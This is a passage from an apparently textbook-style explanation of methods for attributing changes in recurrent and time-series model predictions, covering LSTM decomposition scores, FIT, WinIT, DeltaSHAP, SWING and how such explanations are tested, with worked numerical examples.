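This calculation needs only the output weights and the activations that Ding and Larson recorded. Applying it to the puzzling step 9 of their first heatmap would show whether the predictions fell because the network erased earlier evidence, wrote something negative or closed its output gate.

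### Crediting each word with part of the final prediction

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, split an LSTM's final output among the words it has read. Their first method credits word j with the change in the squashed memory when the network read it, but always uses the output gate from the last step, T:

β_(k,j) = exp(v_k · (o_T ⊙ [tanh(c_j) − tanh(c_(j−1))]))

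Multiplying the scores for all the words gives exp(v_k · h_T), the quantity that the softmax turns into a probability. A score of 1 leaves this product unchanged.

This method ignores what happens to a word's contribution after the network stores it. A word may add a lot to the memory, only for the forget gates to erase most of it before the end. The second method therefore starts from what survives. Repeatedly substituting the equation for the cell state into itself gives

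c_T = e_1 + e_2 + … + e_T, where e_j = (f_(j+1) ⊙ … ⊙ f_T) ⊙ i_j ⊙ g_j

Each e_j is what the network wrote at word j, reduced by every later forget gate. Writing E_j for the sum e_1 + … + e_j, the second score is

γ_(k,j) = exp(v_k · (o_T ⊙ [tanh(E_j) − tanh(E_(j−1))]))

Both methods credit words differently than subtracting successive outputs does, even though the totals agree. For example, suppose the first word of a two-word text writes 1 to the one-unit network above. At the second word, the forget gate is .5, the network writes nothing, and the output gate opens from .2 to .9. The table gives each word's credit in logits, which is the logarithm of Murdoch and Szlam's score.

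| Method | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting successive outputs | +0.76 | +1.32 |
| Cell-state differences (β) | +3.43 | −1.35 |
| Cell-state differences after later forgetting (γ) | +2.08 | 0 |

Every row adds up to +2.08, but the second word's credit is positive, negative or zero depending on the method. The difference in outputs is positive because the prediction rose when the second word arrived. The β score is negative because it leaves out the opening of the gate and reflects only the loss of half the memory. The γ score is zero because the second word added nothing to the memory.

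The γ score doesn't attribute forgetting to the word that causes it. If the second word is "but" and makes the network discard its earlier evidence, the score shows this effect only as less credit for what came before. Both scores also require the last output gate, so they can't be computed until the sequence is complete. This makes them better suited to classifying finished reviews than to monitoring hospital patients in real time.

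Murdoch and Szlam tested their scores by turning them into rules. They ranked phrases of one to five words that consistently had high scores for one class. A simple classifier then searched each text for these phrases in rank order and returned the class of the first match. If the high-scoring phrases are the ones the LSTM relies on, the classifier should come close to the LSTM's accuracy.

The experiments used Yelp reviews, which average 160 words, and single-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The third dataset, WikiMovies, has over 100,000 questions about films, which the network answers by picking a name or other item from a Wikipedia article. For comparison, rules were also extracted using gradients. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

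| Dataset | LSTM | Rules from γ | Rules from β | Rules from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.3 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
| Stanford film sentences | 87.3 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 68.0 |
| WikiMovies | 80.1 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 57.4 |

γ, which accounts for later forgetting, did about five points better than β on Yelp and WikiMovies. On the short film sentences, β did slightly better, but only by about 22 of 1,821 test sentences. This makes sense because a longer text gives the network more time to forget what it stored. Murdoch and Szlam also found the β scores much noisier. For a question about who starred in *West Is West*, γ marked the words "it stars" and the actor's name and left most others neutral, while the β scores varied widely from word to word.

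The rules test whether high-scoring phrases predict the class across many texts, which is weaker than testing whether a word's score in one text is right. For example, the rules classified a negative review as positive because it contained "gets the job done". The full sentence calls the film "a sleepy afternoon rental", and the LSTM classified the review correctly.

In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) report that the γ score and three other methods rate "favorite" as negative or neutral in the phrase "used to be my favorite". Like a step difference, the γ score measures a word's effect given the words before it, so "used to be" can reverse the sign of "favorite". Their new method, contextual decomposition, follows a chosen phrase through the LSTM's equations and splits every hidden state into a part due to the phrase alone and a remainder. When several terms enter a sigmoid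 or tanh together, it averages each term's effect over the possible orders of adding them. It rates "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

They checked the scores for single words against the coefficients of a simple logistic regression. On the film sentences, the correlation was .76 for contextual decomposition, .72 for integrated gradients and at most .51 for the other methods. On Yelp, it was .52 for contextual decomposition and between .34 and .56 for the other methods. These correlations measure agreement with a different model, so they are only indirect evidence about the LSTM.

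Another option is to redesign the network. *NeuroView-RNN* (Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues, 2022) connects the final layer to the hidden states of all the steps, with separate weights for each step, so the output is a sum with one term per step. But each term depends on a hidden state that also reflects all the earlier inputs, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of that step's input. The redesign improved accuracy on most of the fixed-length datasets tested, but lowered it by about two points on film reviews, which vary in length.

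### The average effect of a word

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the change in the hidden state to find out what individual hidden units do. They call h_t − h_(t−1) the model's response to word t. The same word can cause different responses in different sentences, so they average over all its occurrences in a set of texts:

expected response to word w = average of (h_t − h_(t−1)) over every step t at which the word is w

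For an LSTM, they average the changes in the cell state instead, because it carries the long-term memory. They then describe each unit by the words that produce its largest average responses, positive or negative.

In a 600-unit LSTM trained to predict the next word, "he" and "she" affected the units similarly, while "for" affected them very differently. In a smaller network, units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell", but in opposite directions. Most units were harder to label. Ming and colleagues found that a typical word changes almost every unit and that one unit may respond to many words, so a list of the units that contribute to one heatmap cell will often be long.

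The averages also exposed a fault in a sentiment model trained on Yelp reviews. The model was a gated recurrent unit network, a simpler type of recurrent network than the LSTM. Words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the list of words it responded to most. The training data had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the researchers balanced the data and retrained the network, those words appeared on the list, and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

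An average hides the context that a heatmap row depends on. Ming and colleagues compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with the same two clauses in the opposite order. The response to "though" was more negative in the first sentence, where the word followed praise. The average can also include changes that the word didn't cause. If a unit rises at "not" and falls back at the next word, whatever it is, words that often follow "not" will get a negative average. The expected response also leaves out the output weights, so a word can have a large effect on units that hardly influence the prediction.

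### A memory with separate locations

The dynamic key-value memory network (DKVMN), another model of student knowledge, stores its memory in a table of locations that are meant to represent hidden skills. A fixed key for each location determines how relevant it is to a question. The relevance weights w_t(i) add up to 1 over the locations i. To make a prediction, the network reads the average of the locations' contents, using these weights. After the student answers, it updates each location M(i) with an erase vector e_t and an add vector a_t. Ding and Larson's equations for the update simplify to

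M_t(i) − M_(t−1)(i) = w_t(i) × [a_t − e_t ⊙ M_(t−1)(i)]

Ding and Larson plotted this difference at 50 locations for two kinds of EdNet question. The same locations changed whether the student answered correctly or not, which they say fits the idea that a few hidden skills govern each question. But the network's design guarantees most of this result, because the weights w_t(i) depend only on the question, and the student's answer enters only through e_t and a_t. An untrained DKVMN would also concentrate its updates on the same locations for right and wrong answers.

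Ding and Larson's other comparison did test whether each location stood for a skill. One question had tag 77, and the other had tags 77 and 179. If each location stood for a skill, the locations that changed for the two-tag question should have included those that changed for the one-tag question. They didn't, at any memory size Ding and Larson tried. However, each combination of tags counted as a separate skill, so the input didn't indicate that the two questions shared a tag. The network could have learned this only from the students' answers. The result is a good reason not to equate locations with tags, but it doesn't show that the locations are meaningless.

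A change in the table also affects some questions more than others. If the updated locations have almost no weight for a question, its prediction will barely change, no matter how dark those locations look in the plot.

### Large movements and small changes

The hidden state of an ordinary recurrent network can also move a long way without changing a prediction, because the effect depends on the direction of the movement as well as its length. Suppose a network has two hidden units connected to one output by weights of 3 and −3. If both units rise by .5, the state moves a distance of .71, but the logit changes by 3 × .5 − 3 × .5 = 0. If the first unit rises by .05 and the second falls by .05, the state moves only .07, but the logit rises by .3.

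The hidden state can often change in many directions without changing any output. The film-review LSTM in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* has 100 hidden units and one output, so 99 of its 100 independent directions have no immediate effect on the prediction. A student model with 200 hidden units and one output for each of 124 skills has at least 76 such directions. A model with more outputs than hidden units may have none.

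The cell state can change even more freely without affecting the current output. If an entry rises from 3 to 5, its tanh rises only from .995 to 1.000, so the hidden state barely changes. But the larger value will take longer to forget, and may keep a prediction high many steps later. A change that has no effect on the current output can therefore be information the network has stored for later.

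The film-review tool plots the distance between successive hidden states beside the prediction after each word. In one positive review, the largest jumps came at words such as "wonderfully" and "fascinating". The tool's developers write that large jumps often push the prediction further towards one class. Plotting both quantities makes any exceptions easy to find. Where a large jump appears beside a pale heatmap row, the network may have stored something without yet using it.

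Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, base a complete explanation method on such distances. They apply it to MOMENT, a model that forecasts the next 72 values of a series from the last 512. They slide the window along the series one value at a time, record the model's internal vector Z for each window, and measure the movement between neighbouring windows:

m_τ = ‖Z_(τ+1) − Z_τ‖

They call this semantic flow. Each movement reflects both the value that entered the window and the one that dropped out. To score how much the value j steps back matters for a forecast h steps ahead, they add up the latest j movements, with less weight on older ones:

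S(j,h) = Σ m_(t−1−a) × exp(−a/s_h), for a = 0 to j − 1

The constant s_h grows with h, so longer forecasts draw on more of the past. A softmax then turns the scores into shares. The formula doesn't contain the model's output weights, so it can't distinguish movements that affect the forecast from those that don't.

Li and colleagues tested the method by replacing the highest-ranked past values with the average and checking whether the forecast changed more than after control replacements. On weather data, 96.3% of the forecast steps passed, compared with 64.8% for TimeSHAP. The method had or tied for the highest pass rate on three of the four datasets. It took 2 to 15 seconds, while TimeSHAP took 20 to 159. Li and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

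The formula as printed always ranks past values in order of age, whatever the series contains and however the internal vector moves, because no term in the sum is negative and so the score can never fall as j increases. The vector's movements affect only the sizes of the shares, which the replacement test doesn't use. Li and colleagues' map for the weather data concentrates on recent values, so their program may number the values in the opposite direction or differ from the formula in some other way. If the program ranks values purely by recency, the high pass rates mean only that recent values matter most to a forecast. Comparing the method with a rule that always replaces the most recent values would settle this.

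## Which input features caused a change?

A student model receives one answer at a time, so each row of its heatmap corresponds to a single input. A hospital model may receive dozens of measurements every hour. One network that Tonekaboni and colleagues studied uses 8 vital signs, 20 laboratory measurements and fixed facts such as age to predict whether a patient will die within 48 hours. If the predicted risk jumps at 3 a.m., a heatmap shows the jump but not whether blood pressure or oxygen caused it.

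Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at .2 at 2 a.m. New readings of blood pressure and oxygen arrive at 3 a.m., and the risk rises to .7. An analyst reruns the model with only some of the new readings:

| New readings the model receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| neither | .2 |
| blood pressure only | .4 |
| oxygen only | .3 |
| both | .7 |

One reading alone raises the risk by .2, and the other alone raises it by .1. Together they raise it by .5, so .2 of the rise comes from their interaction. The methods below differ in how they treat this interaction, how they fill in a missing reading, and whether they also attribute part of the change to older readings.

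### FIT: how much of the shift one reading explains

Tonekaboni and colleagues call their method FIT, short for feature importance in time. It scores a set S of readings that arrived at step t, which may contain only one reading. Writing p_t for the current prediction, p_(t−1) for the previous one and q_S for the prediction the model would make if only the readings in S had arrived,

score(S) = KL(p_t ‖ p_(t−1)) − KL(p_t ‖ q_S)

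The first term is the size of the whole shift, measured as a KL divergence. The second is the part of the shift that S does not explain.

The model can't accept blanks, so q_S requires values for the readings outside S. FIT gets them from its generator, which learns from patients' records how the next readings depend on the earlier ones and how they vary together. It doesn't need the outcomes. The algorithm then does the following at each step:

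1. Run the model on the record up to step t and on the record up to step t−1.
2. Give the generator the history and the readings in S, and draw many samples of the other readings.
3. Run the model on each completed set of readings and average the predictions, which gives q_S.
4. Subtract the second divergence from the first.

In the example, the whole shift is .583. Blood pressure alone leaves .184 of it unexplained, so it scores .399. Oxygen alone leaves .339 unexplained, so it scores .244. The two scores add up to .643, which is more than the whole shift, so they aren't shares of it.

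A reading gets the highest possible score, equal to the whole shift, if the model would have reached the new prediction from that reading alone. A score of zero means the reading brings the model no closer to the new prediction than it was a step earlier, and a negative score means it moves the model further away. Tonekaboni and colleagues give an example in which the outcome equals twice the first feature plus noise, and the second feature has no effect. The first feature's score equals the whole shift, and the second's is zero.

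The sign of a score doesn't show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk. If the risk had fallen, a reading that explained the fall would also have a positive score. Readings that move the risk in opposite directions can also both have negative scores. In the example, a reading that by itself lowered the risk to .1 would score −.450, and one that by itself raised it to .99 would score −.195. The second score is negative even though the risk did rise, because .99 is further from .7 than .2 is by this divergence.

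Drift can also give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores. The second feature in the illustration scores zero only if the prediction stays where it was while the first feature is missing. Suppose the patient's risk would have drifted from .2 to .3 whatever arrived at 3 a.m. For a reading that the model ignores completely, q_S would then be .3, and the reading would score .244, the same as oxygen. An analyst can correct for this by computing the score of the empty set, with every new reading filled in by the generator, and subtracting it from the other scores.

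The generator can also cause a reading that the model doesn't use to get a positive score. If systolic and diastolic blood pressure usually fall together and the model uses only the diastolic value, the generator can predict that value from the systolic reading, which then gets a positive score. That is reasonable for deciding which measurement to take next, one of the uses Tonekaboni and colleagues have in mind, but it doesn't show which readings the model used.

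When FIT scores each reading by itself, it misses readings that matter only in combination. If a model raises the risk only when a patient has both a fever and low blood pressure, each sign can score close to zero. FIT can also score sets of readings, which Tonekaboni and colleagues consider one of its main advantages, and the score for this pair would reflect the whole shift. But 28 measurements form 378 pairs, so in practice the analyst needs to know which sets to try, such as the results of one blood test.

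### WinIT: effects that appear later

FIT assigns importance only to the readings that have just arrived. Leung and colleagues designed WinIT (windowed feature importance in time) for models that respond to a reading after a delay. WinIT measures how much each reading affected the predictions over the following steps.

Removing a single old reading is a poor test, since the readings after it often contain much the same information. WinIT therefore removes a feature over a whole stretch, from step a to step b, and measures the effect on the prediction at step b:

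i(a,b) = Σ over classes |prediction at b − prediction at b with the feature missing from a to b|

The credit for the reading at step a is the extra effect of starting the stretch one step earlier:

credit(a,b) = i(a,b) − i(a+1,b) if a is before b, and credit(b,b) = i(b,b)

For example, a patient's blood pressure is low at hour 2, but the model's output changes only at hour 4, when the predicted risk is .7 instead of .2. The table shows how WinIT explains the prediction at hour 4. Where the prediction changes, the effect is 1.0 because the probabilities of illness and no illness each move by .5.

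| Hour a | Risk at hour 4 without blood pressure from hour a on | i(a,4) | Credit for hour a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | .2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | .7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | .7 | 0 | 0 |

WinIT credits the change in the prediction at hour 4 to the reading from hour 2. The credits in the last column telescope as step differences do, so they add up to the effect of removing blood pressure over the whole stretch.

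WinIT also uses a generator, which predicts the missing stretch from the history before step a. Unlike FIT's generator, it ignores the other features' values during that stretch, even though those values stay in the record. The record may therefore combine a generated, normal systolic pressure with a real diastolic pressure that has collapsed, and the model's response to that combination may mean little.

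WinIT gives each reading one score by averaging the reading's credits over the predictions at step a and the next N−1 steps. Leung and colleagues used N = 10 in their simulated tests. In the example, the low blood pressure has no effect yet at hour 2, so its score is 0. By hour 4 its score is .33, the average of 0, 0 and 1.0. A doctor watching in real time can learn from WinIT that a reading has already mattered, but not that it will matter later.

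Taking absolute values removes the direction of each effect, so the subtraction can produce a misleading sign. Suppose one reading raises the risk from .4 to .7 and the next brings it back to .4. Removing only the second reading changes the latest prediction by .3 for each of the two outcomes, so i = .6. Removing both readings leaves the prediction at .4, so i = 0. The second reading gets +.6 and the first gets 0 − .6 = −.6, even though the first raised the risk.

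WinIT also doesn't explain the change from one prediction to the next. i(a,b) compares two predictions for step b, one with the feature and one without it. If the risk stays at .7 for the next five hours, the step differences are zero, but WinIT can still attribute the high risk to the low reading from hour 2.

### DeltaSHAP: shares with a direction

DeltaSHAP applies Shapley values to the newest readings only. As a replacement for a missing reading, it uses the feature's last known value, which hospital software often carries forward anyway when a measurement is missing. The algorithm has four steps:

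1. Carry every feature's last value forward into the latest step and run the model.
2. Put the new readings back one at a time in a random order, and record how much each one changes the prediction.
3. Repeat this for 25 random orders and average the changes for each reading.
4. Multiply all the averages by the same factor so that they add up to the total change.

Two new readings can be added in two orders. If blood pressure goes first, it adds .2 and oxygen adds .3. If oxygen goes first, it adds .1 and blood pressure adds .4. The averages are .3 for blood pressure and .2 for oxygen, which add up to the rise of .5.

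With 20 new readings, 25 orders require at most about 500 runs of the model, instead of one for each of 1,048,576 subsets. The fourth step should change nothing apart from rounding errors, although the *DeltaSHAP* paper presents it as a correction for sampling error. Every order starts with no new readings and ends with all of them, so the changes along it already add up to the total.

The next table compares the three methods on the example, assuming that their different ways of filling in missing readings lead to the same predictions. The last column gives the total change in each method's own units.

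| Method | Blood pressure | Oxygen | Sum | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | .399 | .244 | .643 | .583 |
| WinIT, newest readings only | .8 | .6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| DeltaSHAP | +.3 | +.2 | +.5 | +.5 |

FIT, WinIT and DeltaSHAP all rank blood pressure first. FIT scores each reading on its own. WinIT removes each reading from the complete set, so it counts the whole interaction in both readings' scores. DeltaSHAP splits the interaction equally between the readings and is the only one of the three whose scores add up to the change in the prediction.

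Carrying values forward requires no generator, but it affects which features get credit. If a new reading equals the previous one, replacing it with the previous one changes nothing, so its share is exactly zero. If a patient's blood pressure stays at the same dangerously low value for hours, and the model raises its risk estimate each hour because of this, blood pressure gets no credit for any of those rises.

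The total that DeltaSHAP divides also differs from the step difference. DeltaSHAP compares the latest window of readings with the same window after carrying the old values into its last step. Calling this difference Δ,

y_t − y_(t−1) = Δ + (prediction with the old values carried forward − y_(t−1))

The term in brackets is drift, with a repeated reading as the uninformative input. DeltaSHAP leaves this term out. That makes sense for measuring the effect of the new readings, but the shares it assigns then won't add up to the value in the heatmap. If no measurements arrive during an hour, Δ is zero and there is nothing to divide, even if the predicted risk has risen. The *DeltaSHAP* paper acknowledges that the method may miss delayed effects of earlier readings.

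### Turning the change into one function

Kim and colleagues, who also developed DeltaSHAP, found a more general solution in Delta-XAI. Most explanation methods take a function with one output and divide that output among its inputs. They can therefore explain a change if the change itself is the output of a function. For a model f that reads the latest W steps, this function is

g(all readings in either window) = f(later window) − f(earlier window)

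The researchers call g a wrapper because it contains the model without altering it. They used it to adapt existing methods, though a few, including FIT, needed small adjustments. The wrapper's input covers both windows, so an explanation can also attribute the change to older readings. One of their hospital datasets has 32 features and 48-hour windows, so an explanation of the change from one hour to the next has 49 × 32 = 1,568 numbers.

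A simple example shows what the wrapper does. The model computes a weighted sum of three values, with weights .1, .2 and .3 from oldest to newest. The series is 2, 1, 0, 3. The first window (2, 1, 0) scores .2 + .2 + 0 = .4 and the second (1, 0, 3) scores .1 + 0 + .9 = 1.0, so g = 1.0 − .4 = .6. To measure how the reading of 1 contributed to this rise, the analyst can set it to zero in both windows. The first score falls to .2 and the second to .9, so the rise becomes .7. The reading of 1 therefore contributed −.1 to the change, although it increases both scores.

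By default, Kim and colleagues explain the change for the class whose probability rose most. This can mislead readers when the two classes are "sepsis" and "no sepsis". When the risk of sepsis falls, the explanation switches to "no sepsis", so a positive number marks a reading that lowered the risk.

### When two explanations can be subtracted

Explaining each prediction separately and subtracting the results would be convenient, particularly if the hospital already stores an explanation for every hour. Kim and colleagues point out that this gives the same answer as the wrapper if the method is linear, meaning that its explanation of f_2 − f_1 is always its explanation of f_2 minus its explanation of f_1. They count Shapley methods and integrated gradients as linear. These methods are also complete, so the subtracted credits add up to the change in the prediction if both explanations use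 the same baseline, the input that stands for "no information". For this reason, Kim and colleagues had to run GradSHAP, a Shapley method they adapted, on the two windows with a shared baseline.

Subtraction fails for methods that report how important a reading is but not whether it raised or lowered the prediction. Suppose a reading lowers the first prediction by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3. It contributed +0.6 to the change, but its importance is 0.3 both times, so subtraction gives zero. The same problem affects Dynamask, which learns a mask that marks the important readings. Kim and colleagues found that subtracting two Dynamask masks gave a much worse explanation than applying Dynamask to the wrapper. Subtracting the two windows and explaining the model's output on the result doesn't work either, because for a nonlinear model f(a) − f(b) generally differs from f(a − b).

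In *Why did the prediction change?*, Wang (2024) applied the subtraction to models that predict whether a wind turbine's brake pads will fail. The models combine many decision trees, and Shapley values divided each prediction among 318 features. Between 10 and 30 January 2020, one turbine's predicted probability of failure fell from 17.3% to 11.8%. The three feature contributions that changed most all switched sign.

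Wang's software shows each feature's values on the two dates beside the change in its contribution. A feature's contribution also depends on the other features, so it can change while the feature's value stays the same. Wang suggests investigating cases where a contribution changes a lot but the feature's value and the prediction hardly change. A table like this can reveal large effects that cancel out, which a heatmap would show as a pale cell.

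Another of Wang's displays follows the prediction for a single date as that date approaches, using a separate model for each lead time from 30 days down to 0. The differences between two models' Shapley values may not add up to the full change in the prediction, because the models may also give different predictions for the baseline, and none of the turbine's features accounts for that difference.

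### When old readings leave the window

At each step, a sliding-window model gains one item and loses another, and every item in between moves one place. Kim and colleagues' formula for splitting a change, which had two parts for a network that keeps its whole history, therefore has three:

change = credit of the new readings + change in credit of the readings in both windows − former credit of the readings that left

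They call the middle part the delayed effect. With zero as the baseline, the three-weight model gives:

| Reading | Credit in first window | Credit in second window | Change | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .1 × 2 = .2 | none | −.2 | removed |
| 1 | .2 × 1 = .2 | .1 × 1 = .1 | −.1 | delayed |
| 0 | .3 × 0 = 0 | .2 × 0 = 0 | 0 | delayed |
| 3 | none | .3 × 3 = .9 | +.9 | new |
| Total | .4 | 1.0 | +.6 | |

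A heatmap shows only the +.6, beside the reading of 3. It understates what that reading added and hides the two losses.

The problem is worse if the newest reading is 0 instead of 3. The second window is then (1, 0, 0), with a score of .1, so the score falls by .3. Dropping the 2 lowers the score by .2, and moving the 1 to an older position lowers it by .1. The new reading contributed nothing to the fall, but it is printed beside the cold cell.

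"Delayed effect" is a slightly misleading name for the middle part, because the reading of 1 lost half its weight by moving from the middle position to the oldest, not by having a late impact. *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction* proposes a method that gives one attribution to a measurement's value and another to its position in time. In the example, this method would attribute the whole −.1 to position, since the value never changed.

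The split also depends on the baseline. If the series normally sits at 1, an analyst might use a baseline of 1 instead of 0, and each reading's credit is then its weight times its value minus 1, that is, weight × (value − 1). The new reading gets +.6, the delayed part is +.1 and the removed part is −.1. The total is still +.6, but the delayed part has changed sign. The analyst should therefore check whether a part's sign stays the same under another reasonable baseline before interpreting it.

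For a recurrent network that reads windows, there is a simple way to measure the loss of the oldest item without choosing a baseline. Such a network can usually read one extra item, so the analyst can run it on the old window with the new item added:

change = [f(x_1 … x_(W+1)) − f(x_1 … x_W)] + [f(x_2 … x_(W+1)) − f(x_1 … x_(W+1))]

The first bracket is an ordinary step difference, and the second is the effect of dropping x_1. A heatmap of each would show the effects of arriving and departing data separately. The network wasn't trained on windows of W+1 items, but adding one hour to a 48-hour window is a small change from its training inputs. This test can't be used with a model that accepts only fixed-size inputs.

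### SWING: a path through real windows

Kim and colleagues' explanation method, shifted window integrated gradients (SWING), changes the baseline used in ordinary integrated gradients. The ordinary method starts from a baseline input, often all zeros, and moves towards the real input in small steps. At each step, it multiplies the change in each value by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to that value at that point. The sum of these products is the value's credit. On a straight path from zero, the model is run on inputs that did not appear in its training data, such as a patient whose readings are all halved.

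SWING starts from the recent past instead. To explain the change between two windows, it takes the following steps:

1. Use two baselines, the window one step before the earlier window and the window one step before the later one.
2. Draw a path from each baseline to each of the two windows, four paths in all. Where a path spans several steps, it passes through every real window in between.
3. Compute integrated gradients along each path.
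4. For each baseline, subtract the credits on the path to the earlier window from those on the path to the later one, then average the two results.

With a simpler version of the double baseline, the credits wouldn't sum to the change in score. Suppose the series began with a 4, so that the windows are (4, 2, 1), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 3), with scores 1.1, .4 and 1.0. The analyst wants to explain the rise from .4 to 1.0. If each window's only baseline is its own predecessor, the credits for the later window add up to 1.0 − .4 = .6 and those for the earlier one to .4 − 1.1 = −.7. Subtracting the earlier total from the later one gives 1.3, more than twice the actual rise of .6.

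SWING subtracts only paths that share a baseline. Starting from (4, 2, 1), the two paths total −.1 and −.7, a difference of .6. Starting from (2, 1, 0), the first path totals .6 and the second totals 0 because it ends where it began. The difference is again .6, so the average is correct.

The individual credits differ from those with a zero baseline. The next table assigns SWING's credits to readings by when they arrived, as Kim and colleagues' notation implies.

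| Reading | Zero baseline | SWING |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (leaves the window) | −.2 | +.1 |
| 1 | −.1 | −.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −.15 |
| 3 (new) | +.9 | +.75 |
| Total | +.6 | +.6 |

With a zero baseline, the 2 was adding to the score, so its departure counts as a fall. SWING compares the 2 with the 4 that held its place one step earlier. Relative to the 4, the 2 was lowering the score, so its departure counts as a rise. Both results are correct for their baselines. An analyst who wants to know whether an old crisis has dropped out of the window will find the zero baseline easier to interpret, at least if zero means a normal reading.

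Each value in this model has a fixed weight, so the route between two windows doesn't affect the credits. In a neural network the route does affect them, so SWING follows the real record when the two windows are hours apart. Between neighbouring windows, it still moves in a straight line. The midpoint between (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 3) is (1.5, 0.5, 1.5), which was never in the record. For a slowly changing heart rate, such a blend is close to a value the patient could have had. But if a feature records whether the patient is on a ventilator, and this changes between the windows, the model is given values between on and off, which no patient could have.

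SWING needs the model's gradients, while FIT, WinIT and DeltaSHAP need only its predictions. A hospital that buys a risk model as a closed product may not be able to use SWING, but it can still use the wrapper with a method that only removes or replaces readings.

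## How can an explanation of a change be tested?

Anyone who has a model's outputs can reproduce the heatmap by subtracting them again. If the model's predicted risk was .2 at 2 a.m. and .7 at 3 a.m., it rose by .5, but the claim that low blood pressure caused the rise is a hypothesis. If it is right, replacing the blood pressure reading should shrink the rise, and most of the rise should remain after replacing something irrelevant.

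Researchers test attribution methods in three main ways. They create artificial data in which they know which inputs determine the output, they remove the inputs that a method ranks highest and measure the effect, or they check that the explanation changes when they randomise the model's weights. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Artificial data with known causes

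Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT, their method for scoring newly arrived readings, on several artificial datasets. The simplest, Spike, has three signals over 80 steps, and a spike in one of them switches the label. A correct explanation therefore marks at most one of the 240 readings. In the State dataset, the outcome depends on one signal until a hidden state changes, and then on another. Tonekaboni and colleagues count a reading as important only if it comes from the relevant signal at the moment of a state change.

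They report two scores, the AUROC and the AUPRC. The AUROC is the AUC used in the knowledge-tracing studies, applied to important and unimportant readings instead of correct and incorrect answers. The AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is roughly the average share of important readings among those a method ranks highest. The AUPRC is the harder test when important readings are rare.

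| Method | Spike AUROC | Spike AUPRC | State AUROC | State AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | .968 | .866 | .798 | .171 |
| Augmented occlusion | .942 | .932 | .554 | .025 |
| Occlusion | .943 | .894 | .538 | .023 |
| Integrated gradients | .926 | .671 | .565 | .041 |
| LIME | .926 | .010 | .482 | .027 |

The AUROC isn't enough on its own. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around an input, scores .926 on Spike, although almost none of its top-ranked readings are correct. On State, FIT does far better than the other methods, but its AUPRC of .171 means that most of the readings it ranked highly were wrong according to the answer key. On Spike, FIT has a lower AUPRC than augmented occlusion, a simple method that replaces a reading with values the same feature takes elsewhere in the data.

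The answer key for State is also debatable. The outcome depends on the relevant signal at every step, so a network that has learned the rule will respond to every reading of that signal. But only the readings at a state change count as correct answers. Tonekaboni and colleagues found that gradient methods picked the right signal but kept marking it for as long as the state lasted, which counts as a mistake under this key. This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to explain shifts, but it favours a method designed to score shifts.

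Leung and colleagues made Spike harder by having the label switch two steps after the spike. FIT's AUPRC fell from .803 to .002 and augmented occlusion's from .944 to .005, while that of their own method, WinIT, fell only from 1.0 to .996. FIT scores the readings that arrive when the prediction changes, which is now two steps after the spike. A plain heatmap of step differences would have the same problem.

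The scores also differ between studies of the same dataset. On Spike, occlusion had an AUPRC of .894 in the first study and .187 in Leung and colleagues' (with large differences between their five runs). Integrated gradients had .671 in the first and .378 in the second. Each team trained its own networks, and in an artificial dataset only the causes of the labels are known. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that a network is not guaranteed to rely on the readings that generated the label.

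### Tests with arithmetic

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, reduced this uncertainty by training LSTMs on two tasks, addition and subtraction, that allow almost no shortcuts. Every item in a sequence holds one number, in either its first or its second slot. The network must add the only two numbers in first slots, or subtract the later one from the earlier one, and ignore the rest. They trained 50 networks for each task, each with a single hidden unit, until the mean squared error was below .0001. For a sum, the correct attributions are the two numbers themselves, and every other item should get zero.

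They compared occlusion, which replaces an item with zeros, with several methods that use the network's internal values, including contextual decomposition and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Contextual decomposition tracks a phrase's contribution through the LSTM's equations. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed. An LSTM's gates complicate this because a gate multiplies a signal, and it isn't obvious how to divide the credit between the two. A version called LRP-all gives all of it to the signal.

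On addition, four methods recovered the two numbers almost perfectly: occlusion, contextual decomposition, LRP-all, and the gradient multiplied by the input. Three other versions of LRP, which give the gates a share of the relevance, did not. On subtraction, occlusion failed too, plausibly because the network must treat the first number differently from the second. If an analyst deletes the first number, the network reads the second as the first, so the deletion changes more than the first number's contribution.

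Arras and colleagues also define two versions of occlusion for classifiers. One measures the change in the class's probability, and the other measures the change in its raw score, the counterpart of a logit. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compares them with other methods on a network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, by deleting words in the order each method ranks them. When the highest-ranked words were deleted first, occlusion, LRP-all and contextual decomposition did about equally well, followed by the gradient multiplied by the input. When the lowest-ranked words were deleted first, which should disturb the prediction as little as possible, occlusion measured in probabilities did best, followed by the raw-score version.

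This test favors occlusion, because occlusion ranks words by the effect of deleting them and the test also deletes words. Occlusion's failure on subtraction shows that a method can predict the effects of deletion well and still misstate what each input contributed.

### Removing the inputs ranked as important

Real hospital records don't show which readings matter to a model, so explanations are usually tested by removing the readings they mark as important. Later readings often repeat the information in an earlier one, so Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced each important reading, and all later readings of that feature, with the value from just before it. Leung and colleagues object that this favours methods that mark early readings. In a 48-hour record, marking a reading at hour 5 overwrites 44 values, while marking one at hour 47 overwrites two.

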